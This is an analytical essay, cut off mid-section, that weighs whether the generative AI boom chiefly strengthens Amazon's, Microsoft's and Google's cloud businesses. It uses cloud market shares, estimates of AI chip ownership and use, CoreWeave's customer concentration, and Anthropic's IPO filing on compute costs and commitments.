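# The claim that the generative AI boom mainly strengthens the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

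## What the claim says and who makes it

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. Customers pay for the storage, processing power or ready-made software they use, and the provider runs the machines in large buildings called data centres. Three American services, known as the big three, account for most of the market: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have spent very large sums on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Most of that software runs in data centres. Some critics of the technology industry conclude that the boom mainly strengthens the three companies that rent out the machines, whatever it does for the younger firms that sell the AI products.

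Renting appeals to customers because it replaces capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and servers) with a bill that rises and falls with use. The provider buys and owns those assets instead. Tan and Thelen call this the "cloud business model". Providers court a fairly small number of very large corporate clients, and their success depends more on processing power and the equipment behind it than on data.

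### Why AI needs so much computing power

An AI model needs computing power at two stages. In training, a company builds the model by processing enormous quantities of text or images and adjusting the model's internal numbers. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Both stages involve simple arithmetic repeated on a huge scale. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics, suit this work because they carry out many calculations at once. The industry uses "compute" to mean both this computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it.

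The need for compute has grown fast. In *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 guide from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, Vipra and Myers West cite estimates that the compute used in AI models doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. For the very largest models since 2015, the doubling time is nearer ten months. They estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million, including the trial and error before the final run. A single answer costs very little, but a popular model gives hundreds of millions of them, and their total cost can exceed that of training. Training also ends, while inference continues for as long as people use the model, so whoever hosts a popular model has a steady customer.

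### AI Now's argument

Vipra and Myers West start from competition between models. Larger models were more capable, so a company competing at the top had to build a model bigger than the best existing one, and the chips for that were in short supply. In 2023 even Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs among the risks in its annual report. Scarcity gives market power to companies that hold the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had about 65 percent of the whole cloud market at the start of that year, held many of them.

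A start-up had few ways to avoid the large cloud companies. One server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost $300,000 to $400,000, and people who could use such equipment well were also scarce. The start-up could accept cloud credits, which are vouchers for computing time, or sign another kind of contract with a large technology company. It could also build on a model hosted by a firm such as OpenAI or Hugging Face, but those firms had partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon, so part of the money still reached a large cloud company. Vipra and Myers West repeat Google's claim that 70 percent of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, but they advise readers to be skeptical of it.

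Finally, Vipra and Myers West infer that cloud owners have strong reasons to keep AI large, since companies that have spent billions on data centres want them full, and large models fill them. They draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research can win because it suits the available machines, whatever its other merits. The motive is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether it affected how AI developed. By Vipra and Myers West's own account, larger models worked better, which would have been reason enough for any company to build them, whether or not it owned a cloud. Their evidence is about incentives and doesn't include a case in which a cloud owner denied resources to a smaller method that worked equally well, which would settle the question.

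The claim also leaves out firms that Vipra and Myers West treat as equally important. They describe two other companies as dominant, Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them and took roughly 70 to 80 percent of the revenue in the most advanced class of chip production. They call Oracle, an older software company with about 5 percent of the cloud market, a "surprise success story", partly because some start-ups preferred a supplier that did not compete with them. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinationals, similarly reports that 11 of the 12 start-ups in its sample used Nvidia chips, and that the chips of Amazon, Google and Microsoft seemed to supplement these rather than replace them. The 2023 argument therefore presents the big three as powerful sellers that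 buy from a supplier with a great deal of power over them.

In the second chapter of *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, the AI Now Institute made a bolder case. It observed that few companies had found a way to profit from AI, and argued that the "quickest path to AI profit" was through the extra demand for cloud services. Every answer from a chatbot uses computing time that somebody pays for, whether or not the chatbot's maker turns a profit. Unlike Oracle and the newer cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have data, talent and established products through which to sell AI. Microsoft, for example, can put a model into its office software, and Google can put one into search.

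The chapter addresses the obvious objection that using the big three's cloud no more makes a small AI company their prop than using electricity makes a bakery a prop of the electricity monopoly. AI Now replies that the smaller companies are locked in, meaning they cannot change supplier without heavy cost. A consultancy such as Deloitte, already tied to Google's cloud, will find it easiest to offer its government clients Google's AI model as well. This reply depends on evidence of lock-in, but much of the evidence in the chapter shows only use. Sagitec, which sells software for government benefits, runs on Azure, and the data company Palantir runs on AWS, but neither fact shows what it would cost them to leave.

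### Rikap's version

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), written for the British think tank Common Wealth. She starts from the premise that a company can control a business it does not own. In hotel franchising, for example, somebody else owns the hotel, but the chain owns the brand, dictates how the hotel operates and takes a share of the revenue. Rikap thinks the large technology companies have much the same relationship with start-ups, universities and even big corporate customers.

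On this theory, they control knowledge. A firm that innovates earns an extra profit, which Rikap calls an intellectual rent, until its rivals catch up. Secrecy and intellectual property rights can delay them. An "intellectual monopoly" is a company that does this continually, turning knowledge and data that many others helped to produce into its own assets. The cloud makes this easier because customers pay to use a provider's software but cannot look inside it, so they do not learn to make it themselves. A start-up may begin on free credits, build with the provider's tools and then sell its product in the provider's online marketplace. AWS, for example, takes a fee in its marketplace and must approve price changes. Rikap calls such firms "endless rent payers". She allows that larger companies can look for alternatives, which is an important qualification for a customer as large as OpenAI.

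Google, Microsoft and Amazon extend their control through investment and research. They supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, according to the Common Wealth report, and some of that money came back to them as payment for computing. They also hire academics, often part-time, and have staff on the committees of the main research conferences. Google had nine of the 39 organisers of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Rikap's main example is OpenAI, which she calls a Microsoft "satellite". That description fitted the terms of their partnership in 2024 better than it fits the later terms.

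Some of this evidence is weaker than Rikap suggests. To show how far the influence reaches, she mapped the investors that appeared most often among the top five backers of AI start-ups. She found at least one technology giant in nearly every cluster, and took this to mean that the giants control most of the field. But her giants include Samsung, SAP and Tencent, and a top-five investor does not necessarily control the start-up. Two start-up programmes, Techstars and Y Combinator, funded more companies than Google did, while Microsoft ranked tenth and Amazon lower. The two-thirds share of the money is stronger evidence, though it mostly reflects the few start-ups that raised the largest sums.

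Rikap's ideas have reached a wider audience through Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast by the technology critic Paris Marx. The notes to the January episode *How Cloud Giants Cement Their Power w/ Cecilia Rikap* (2025) describe how Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain power as companies become dependent on their clouds, and how generative AI makes the problem worse, which implies that the dependence came before the boom. She returned that August for *Why Countries Must Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2025), about states' reliance on American technology companies, and again in July 2026 for *How Cloud Giants Wield Their Power Against Us All* (2026). According to its description in The Nation, that episode covers "infrastructure and intellectual monopolies" and influence over politics, the economy and the way society sees the world. Her 2026 book, *The Rulers* (Verso Books), is similarly broad and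 draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open source, AI conferences and patents.

If chips became plentiful and cheap, AI Now's 2023 argument would no longer hold. Rikap's still would, because in her account the cloud companies also control the software, the data and the research agenda.

### Four premises, and what would count against them

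Put together, the claim rests on four premises:

1. The big three control the compute that AI needs.
2. The boom's money flows mainly to them.
3. AI companies' dependence on them gives them power.
4. That power lasts.

Part of the claim can be true while another part is false. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could own most of the machines but lose money on them, or do very well for five years and then lose their largest customers.

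Microsoft, Amazon and Google's control of compute would be doubtful if buyers had good alternatives. Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, reported signs of this in spring 2025: many providers, buyers using several of them, new entrants growing fast and some indication of falling prices. But prices can fall because chips improve, even where sellers face little competition. And a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, is much less of an alternative if its main customer is Microsoft, Amazon or Google. AI Now makes this point about CoreWeave, which depended heavily on Microsoft when it went public in 2025. The best measure of control would be who owns the AI chips and who can use them. Cloud market share is a poor substitute, because that market also includes much ordinary storage, databases and office software.

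Revenue is the wrong measure of who gains financially, because a cloud company can double its revenue and pass most of the gain on to Nvidia, builders and electricity suppliers. The claim would be weaker if chipmakers or the AI labs (the companies that build leading models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) kept more of the profit, or if the cloud companies never recovered their capital expenditure. Their investments in customers make the gains harder to calculate. When Amazon invests in a lab that then spends the money on AWS, Rikap sees Amazon gaining twice, but one could also see the investment as a discount given in return for shares in the lab.

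A supplier has power over a dependent customer only when it can make the customer accept something the customer would refuse if it were free to leave. A lab that gave way on price, exclusivity or access to its technology because it had no other supplier would be evidence of such power. Labs that switch clouds, split their orders and win better terms would be evidence against it, as would a lab so large that its cloud provider could not risk losing it. AI Now already describes the relationship between labs and clouds as moving from exclusivity towards "mutual dependence", which is weaker than control.

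Whether the power lasts depends on entrenchment, meaning that the position becomes harder for rivals to take away. Neither growth nor size alone shows this. Evidence against entrenchment would include labs building their own data centres, customers moving without heavy costs, or newer suppliers taking share year after year. Long contracts are harder to interpret. A compute commitment, in which a lab promises to buy a set amount of computing over several years, ties the lab to the seller for that time, but signing commitments with several sellers gives each one less leverage over the lab.

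### Whether anything could refute "Big Tech wins either way"

AI Now's 2025 chapter adds a claim that these tests seem unable to disprove. According to the chapter, the cloud companies profit if compute stays scarce, because they control it, and also if models become more efficient, because cheaper AI gets used more. The chapter also claims, in a heading, that Big Tech wins "Even If the AI Boom Doesn't Pan Out". Rikap makes a similar point in the title of a briefing that Common Wealth lists from the same month, *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*. If every outcome confirmed the claim, we would learn nothing about the world from it, so we should ask what its proponents would have to be wrong about for it to be false.

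The part about efficiency does make a prediction, which would be false if models became cheaper to run and spending on cloud AI fell. The prediction depends on the Jevons paradox, the observation that a cheaper resource can attract so much extra use that total consumption rises. AI Now itself describes one way spending might fall. If models shrink enough, Apple can run powerful ones on its own devices, and cloud companies earn nothing from requests processed entirely on a phone.

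Cheap Chinese models have partly tested the prediction. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft, Google and Amazon quickly offered it on their own clouds, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. AI Now would expect this. It also points out that Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent on the news while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose, but its list of gainers leaves out Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2026 another cheap Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, set off a fall in the shares of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The investment research firm Morningstar, in *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment*, thought the selling was misplaced. Share prices reflect only what investors expect, but some investors evidently did not believe that the cloud companies would benefit whichever models succeeded.

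The claim that the cloud companies would win even after a bust is harder to support. AI Now argues that they could turn data centres over to ordinary cloud work, let leases lapse and leave electricity companies and their customers to pay for unused power plants. But it also concedes that buildings designed for dense clusters of hot GPUs are not so easy to convert, and that a collapse could strand billions of dollars of equipment. Its historical parallel also weakens the argument. After the dot-com crash of 2000, private equity firms bought underused data centres and sold them at a profit in the cloud boom a few years later, so the gain went to the buyers rather than the companies that had overbuilt.

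"Win" may only mean that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would lose less than CoreWeave or OpenAI. That is likely, but it would be true of almost any rich company in a slump. "Win" may also mean that they would end up stronger than if the boom had never happened. Large write-offs, AI data centres sold at a loss, or a cloud business smaller than it would have been had its earlier growth continued could refute that. Demand for AI has not collapsed, so this part of the claim is still a forecast.

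## Whether the three companies control the computing power

People who argue about who controls AI's computing power use different measures. Some cite a company's share of cloud spending, which covers everything customers rent, from AI chips to ordinary file storage. Others cite the share of the world's AI chips it owns, or how much chip capacity it uses, including what it rents from others. These measures can rank companies differently. Amazon sells more cloud services than Google but owns about half as much AI computing power, and OpenAI, one of the heaviest users of AI chips, owns almost none.

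### Shares of cloud spending

The usual figures for cloud spending come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. They cover rented servers and storage, platforms on which developers build software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, for the trade magazine CRN, that this market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year. Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. A year earlier, the market was worth $106.9 billion and their shares were 29, 20 and 13 percent (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

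The three companies' combined share therefore fell from 63 to 61 percent. (The rounded shares for 2025 add up to 62, but Synergy's own total is 63.) Their combined sales rose by roughly half, from about $67 billion to about $102 billion. That $35 billion increase was just under 60 percent of the whole market's $61 billion growth. The other sellers' combined sales grew faster, by about two-thirds, from a much lower base.

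Because of rounding, the three companies could account for anywhere from about 52 to 63 percent of the growth, and their combined share could have fallen by four points or hardly at all. The revenues the companies reported rose by 56 percent in total, about as fast as the market, but those revenues include some products outside Synergy's definition, such as Google's office software.

Adding up the shares also treats Amazon, Microsoft and Google as a single seller, when they compete with one another. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of every seller's squared market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred firms with 1 percent each score 100. The three companies' part of the index was:

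- Third quarter of 2025: 29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410
- Third quarter of 2026: 26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

The smaller sellers add only about 65 points to the 2026 figure, because none has more than 4 percent of the market. The total is about the same as for a market split equally between seven or eight firms. More than half of the fall came from Google catching up with Amazon. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each lost the same proportion of its market share, their combined contribution to the figure would have dropped only to about 1,365.

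On Synergy Research Group's later figures, the three companies kept about the same share of a market that grew two and a half times, from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. Their combined share was 61 percent in 2023, 62 in 2024, 63 in 2025 and 61 in 2026. AI Now's 2023 guide gave Amazon 32 percent, Microsoft 23 and Google 10, a total of 65, but in November 2025 Synergy put the total for the third quarter of 2023 at 61. Synergy had probably revised its estimates or its definition of the market in the meantime, so the four-point gap between the guide's total and the 2026 share probably reflects that revision rather than a loss of share.

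Some published totals are also unreliable. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gave the three a combined 67 percent for the second quarter, which would mean they lost six points in the following three months. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, has said that quarterly shifts tend to be minimal, so the 67 percent figure is probably a mistake or based on a different definition.

### Who owns the AI chips

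Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers AI chips but not ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, converts every type of chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed at simple arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. The conversion doesn't account for differences in memory and software, and it works better for training than for inference.

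Epoch AI estimates that by this measure five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because they own data centres on the largest scale.

Nobody publishes a full list of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker sold from the maker's revenue and average prices, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital expenditure, and adjusts for the lower prices that the biggest buyers probably pay. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design for themselves. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range for each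 result. Google's own chips, for instance, come to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

These ranges are wide, and Epoch AI has also described the five companies' share more loosely, as about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. In both versions, a few companies own most of the chips, and their share rose modestly over two years.

The 71 percent includes Meta, which has no cloud business, and Oracle, which isn't one of the big three, so it overstates the case for the claim. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for each company: about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft and 2.5 million for Amazon. Together they have about 11 million of the world's roughly 20 million, or 55 percent.

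| | Cloud spending, Q3 2025 | Cloud spending, Q3 2026 | AI compute owned, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | about 12% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | about 17% |
| Google | 13% | 16% | about 25% |
| All three | 63% | 61% | about 55% |

The three companies rank in the opposite order in cloud services and in AI computing power. Amazon has led cloud services since long before the boom, and Google gets about four-fifths of its AI computing power from chips it designed itself.

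Customers cannot rent all of that 55 percent. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest serves its AI lab Google DeepMind and other internal work, such as recommending content. Microsoft, however, controls more compute than it owns, because it rents some chips from neoclouds and sublets them to its customers.

The ownership estimate is also nearly a year old, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, new purchases can change the shares quickly. Nvidia said that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but this is some reason to doubt that the five companies' share kept rising.

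### Who uses the AI chips

Much of the critics' argument concerns AI labs that rent their machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading labs were using at the end of 2025:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta's AI lab: 1.00 million
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket company SpaceX: 0.62 million

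The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips using the power needs of each model that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave nearly the same result. The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are uncertain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide up their chips.

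Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation at that time, fewer than the 20 million sold, because new chips take months to install. The five labs therefore used somewhat under 40 percent of the working total, including 15 to 20 percent used by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that rent. The remaining chips were used to run other companies' models, select the posts and advertisements people see, or do other work, such as generating video.

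Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the critics are right that these labs depend on other companies' machines. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't own all of those machines. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, while OpenAI rented from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft. The companies that owned the chips also had plenty of other uses for them.

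This may change, because the labs' computing power is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two labs that together had a fifth of all AI compute kept up that difference, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and limited chip production would probably slow the labs before then. But even a few years of such growth would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google much more reliant on two customers.

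### The new cloud sellers

New sellers have also entered the market. Haranas reported that in the third quarter of 2026, Oracle had 4 percent of cloud spending, SpaceX 3 percent, Anthropic and CoreWeave 2 percent each, and OpenAI about 1 percent. SpaceX and Anthropic were in Synergy's top ten for the first time. Together the five companies had about 12 percent of the market, not far short of Google's share. If newcomers can grow this fast, it is hard to argue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google decide who gets computing power.

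Anthropic and OpenAI are weak examples, however, because a company can sell cloud services without owning the machines. A business that pays Anthropic for access to its models is using chips that Anthropic rents, many of them from Amazon and Google. Without the two labs, the newcomers' share drops to about 9 percent. Google, in third place, still has four times the share of Oracle, the next largest seller. Dinsdale expects many of the new companies to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or be sold.

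SpaceX is a better example, since it owns two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of the older one, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025. Anthropic had depended on Amazon and Google, but it found a large amount of compute elsewhere, though perhaps at a high price. Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone, has also rented capacity from SpaceX. But SpaceX's position in the market depends heavily on one contract. Its 3% share of a $168 billion quarter is about $5 billion, of which Anthropic alone would pay $3.75 billion at the full rate.

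### Nvidia's choice of customers

Nvidia can also influence how much competition the big three face. By the end of 2025, it had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100 chips, around two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. When its chips are scarce, Nvidia can turn a small cloud company into a serious rival by supplying it first.

CoreWeave's history fits this account. It offered customers one of Nvidia's new Blackwell systems in February 2025, about a quarter after Nvidia began earning significant revenue from that generation of chips. Epoch AI notes that at least some neoclouds get priority access to new chips, and that hyperscalers may too. But Nvidia doesn't seem to favour neoclouds on price. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. Nvidia clearly kept CoreWeave well supplied,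 but it is less clear that Nvidia held chips back from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to do so.

Nvidia's influence over the three companies also differs. Google could carry on with its own chips if Nvidia supplied it with fewer. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, but still got most of its AI compute from Nvidia. Microsoft is the most exposed, because nearly all of its AI compute comes from Nvidia.

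### How far CoreWeave depends on Microsoft

AI Now's point about CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft was true when CoreWeave prepared to go public. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had supplied 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and one other customer 15 percent. Microsoft's share rose to about 67 percent in 2025, according to CoreWeave's next annual report, as quoted on a wiki page called *Primary documents*.

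CoreWeave was also small compared with its competitors. It owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 4 percent of the world total and a thirteenth of the combined total of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue. If it also used two-thirds of CoreWeave's chips, counting that portion as Microsoft's would raise the three companies' share of AI compute from 55 to about 58 percent.

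By late 2026, CoreWeave depended much less on Microsoft for revenue. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) found that CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 30 percent of revenue in the September quarter. The filing identifies customers only by letter, but Microsoft's share cannot be above 30 percent, which is less than half of what it was in 2025.

This could have happened without Microsoft cutting its spending. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent in a year to $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), and 30 percent of that is $1.1 billion. Two-thirds of its revenue a year earlier would have been about $0.9 billion. If Microsoft is still the largest customer, it probably pays slightly more than before, while other customers' spending has risen from under half a billion dollars to about $2.6 billion.

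The change was already visible in CoreWeave's unfilled orders in late 2025. No customer made up more than about 35 percent of them, compared with about 85 percent at the start of that year, according to a summary of *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The summary also lists large new contracts with Meta, OpenAI and an unnamed hyperscaler. AI Now's point therefore holds only in a weaker form, because CoreWeave still relies on a handful of very large technology companies but no longer gets most of its revenue from Microsoft.

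Although CoreWeave has become less dependent, it is still only a limited alternative for customers who want to leave Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because it has little spare capacity. In August 2026 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). Its unfilled orders stood at $104.2 billion, about seven years of revenue at the September quarter's rate, though it will work through them faster as it opens more data centres. The hourly price of renting a GPU also rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, on Epoch AI's figures, whereas Copenhagen Economics had reported signs of falling prices a year earlier. While chips are this scarce, any company that already has them can charge more, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of them.

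## Whether the money ends up with the three companies

The answer depends on the measure, because a company can take in a lot of money and keep very little. Revenue is what customers pay. Operating income is what remains after operating costs, including depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. Free cash flow is the cash left after capital expenditure, and it can be negative even at a profitable company if it is building fast. Market value is what investors think the whole company is worth, which depends mostly on the profits they expect later.

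### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of any AI lab. They are in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that an American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The form appeared on October 26, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue for that quarter was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, or 58 percent of revenue.

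*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found that Anthropic's compute cost roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55 percent of it in the first half of 2026. The share fell to about 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose again over the summer because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which the company said cost "significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts.

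Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching scheme. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of the business, because $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in nine months was an accounting adjustment to its financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

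### Where the compute money goes

Anthropic has disclosed the minimum it must pay each of its main cloud suppliers under contract, whether or not it uses the capacity. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon $110.0 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion by June 2033. Sean calculates that these minimums average roughly $34 billion a year.

SpaceX may receive more than that. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, more than twice the $15 billion that Epoch AI reported for the earlier agreement. Zinner notes that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so the full sum is far from certain. Anthropic may also pay Google and Amazon more than their minimums.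 Still, SpaceX, which is outside the big three, could be Anthropic's largest supplier for at least some months.

Press reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. The original filing left its own total blank, and reporters added up different contracts:

- $441 billion is the part that Anthropic cannot cancel, 70 percent of seven contracts worth $630 billion, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.
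- $567 billion is the top of a range. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027 to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for delivery from 2028.
- $750 billion combines at least $475 billion of cloud purchases with leases of chips, in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rounded the total to $800 billion.
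- $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total from the first amendment, for all purchase commitments and leases. It leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity that Forlini included.

A second amendment raised the last figure to $900.9 billion. About half of this is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion within a year, and the rest is due by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

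The minimum payments owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of the total. The later capacity uses Google's chips, and Google is one of several companies supplying it. Even if Google received all the money for that capacity, the three companies' share would be only about 40 percent. Much of the rest goes to SpaceX, to smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda, and into Anthropic Direct, a plan under which Anthropic leases equipment for data centres that partners run for it. Those leases come to $125.2 billion over five years. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion for the rent at 9 percent interest.

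### Following a customer's dollar

If a customer pays Anthropic one dollar, 58 cents goes on compute at the third quarter's rate. If all of that went to AWS, and AWS earned its average margin of 39 percent, it would keep about 22 cents as operating income and spend the other 36 on costs. Chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully, so up to 29 cents might pay for equipment. If Nvidia supplied all of it at its autumn 2025 operating margin of 63 percent, Nvidia would make about 18 cents in operating income.

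This is only a rough illustration. A customer as large as Anthropic probably pays less than AWS's average price, which would reduce Amazon's share. Nvidia's share would be reduced by the cost of electricity and staff, and by Anthropic's use of Amazon's and Google's own chips to run some of its models. The example still shows how a cloud company and a chip maker can both profit from a dollar that earns the lab almost nothing.

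Some customers buy Claude through a cloud company instead, for example on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several labs. Anthropic records all of a $100 sale made this way as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic regards itself as the principal, the party responsible for delivering the product. For some of its partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. In an example from Semafor, OpenAI counts 20 cents of a customer's dollar where Anthropic counts all of it. A person familiar with the figures told Semafor that the difference was worth up to $8 billion in annualised revenue.

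Adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' therefore counts some money twice. Suppose the cloud company keeps a $20 fee from that $100 sale and also charges Anthropic $50 for computing. Even if it books only those two amounts, the companies together report $170 of revenue from a customer who spent $100. Part of the money is counted a third time as a chip maker's sales. Adding up operating income instead avoids this problem, because each company subtracts what it pays the others.

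### When the supplier is also the investor

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon did this with Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2025, it put $8.0 billion into notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026, it bought about $5.0 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps linked to the delivery of computing capacity. Anthropic signed its $110.0 billion commitment to AWS the same month.

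The concern that such deals make demand look stronger than it is was fair in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's compute cost twice its revenue and investors had to cover at least half the bill, but it is weaker now. Even if Anthropic draws all $20 billion of Amazon's new money, that equals 18 percent of what Anthropic has promised AWS. Google bought $10 billion of shares in March and may invest up to $20 billion more, which together would equal about 25 percent of the $121.3 billion minimum Anthropic has promised Google. Anthropic has also kept most of what investors have given it so far. It had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion, Mowshowitz points out, so customers must have paid for most of the computing.

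Anthropic's stock-market value supports Rikap's view that Amazon gains twice from such a deal. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, and $6.2 billion of its older notes did not convert into shares because that would have taken Amazon over the cap. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A 12 percent stake would be worth $210 billion, about three years of AWS's operating income at its latest rate. Amazon could not sell so many shares at once without lowering the price, but the stake is clearly worth far more than it cost.

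Most of Anthropic's market value nevertheless belongs to others. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent, and Amazon and Google together can own at most 27 percent unless they waive their caps. Microsoft also owns shares. The founders, staff and other investors hold most of the rest, so market value is a poor measure for arguing that the boom mainly enriches the cloud companies.

### Testing the word "chiefly"

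Amazon (2026) reported AWS's results for the quarter that ended in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's for the same quarter. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, lists $40.6 billion next to Azure, but this is the operating income of a division that also sells Microsoft's office software.

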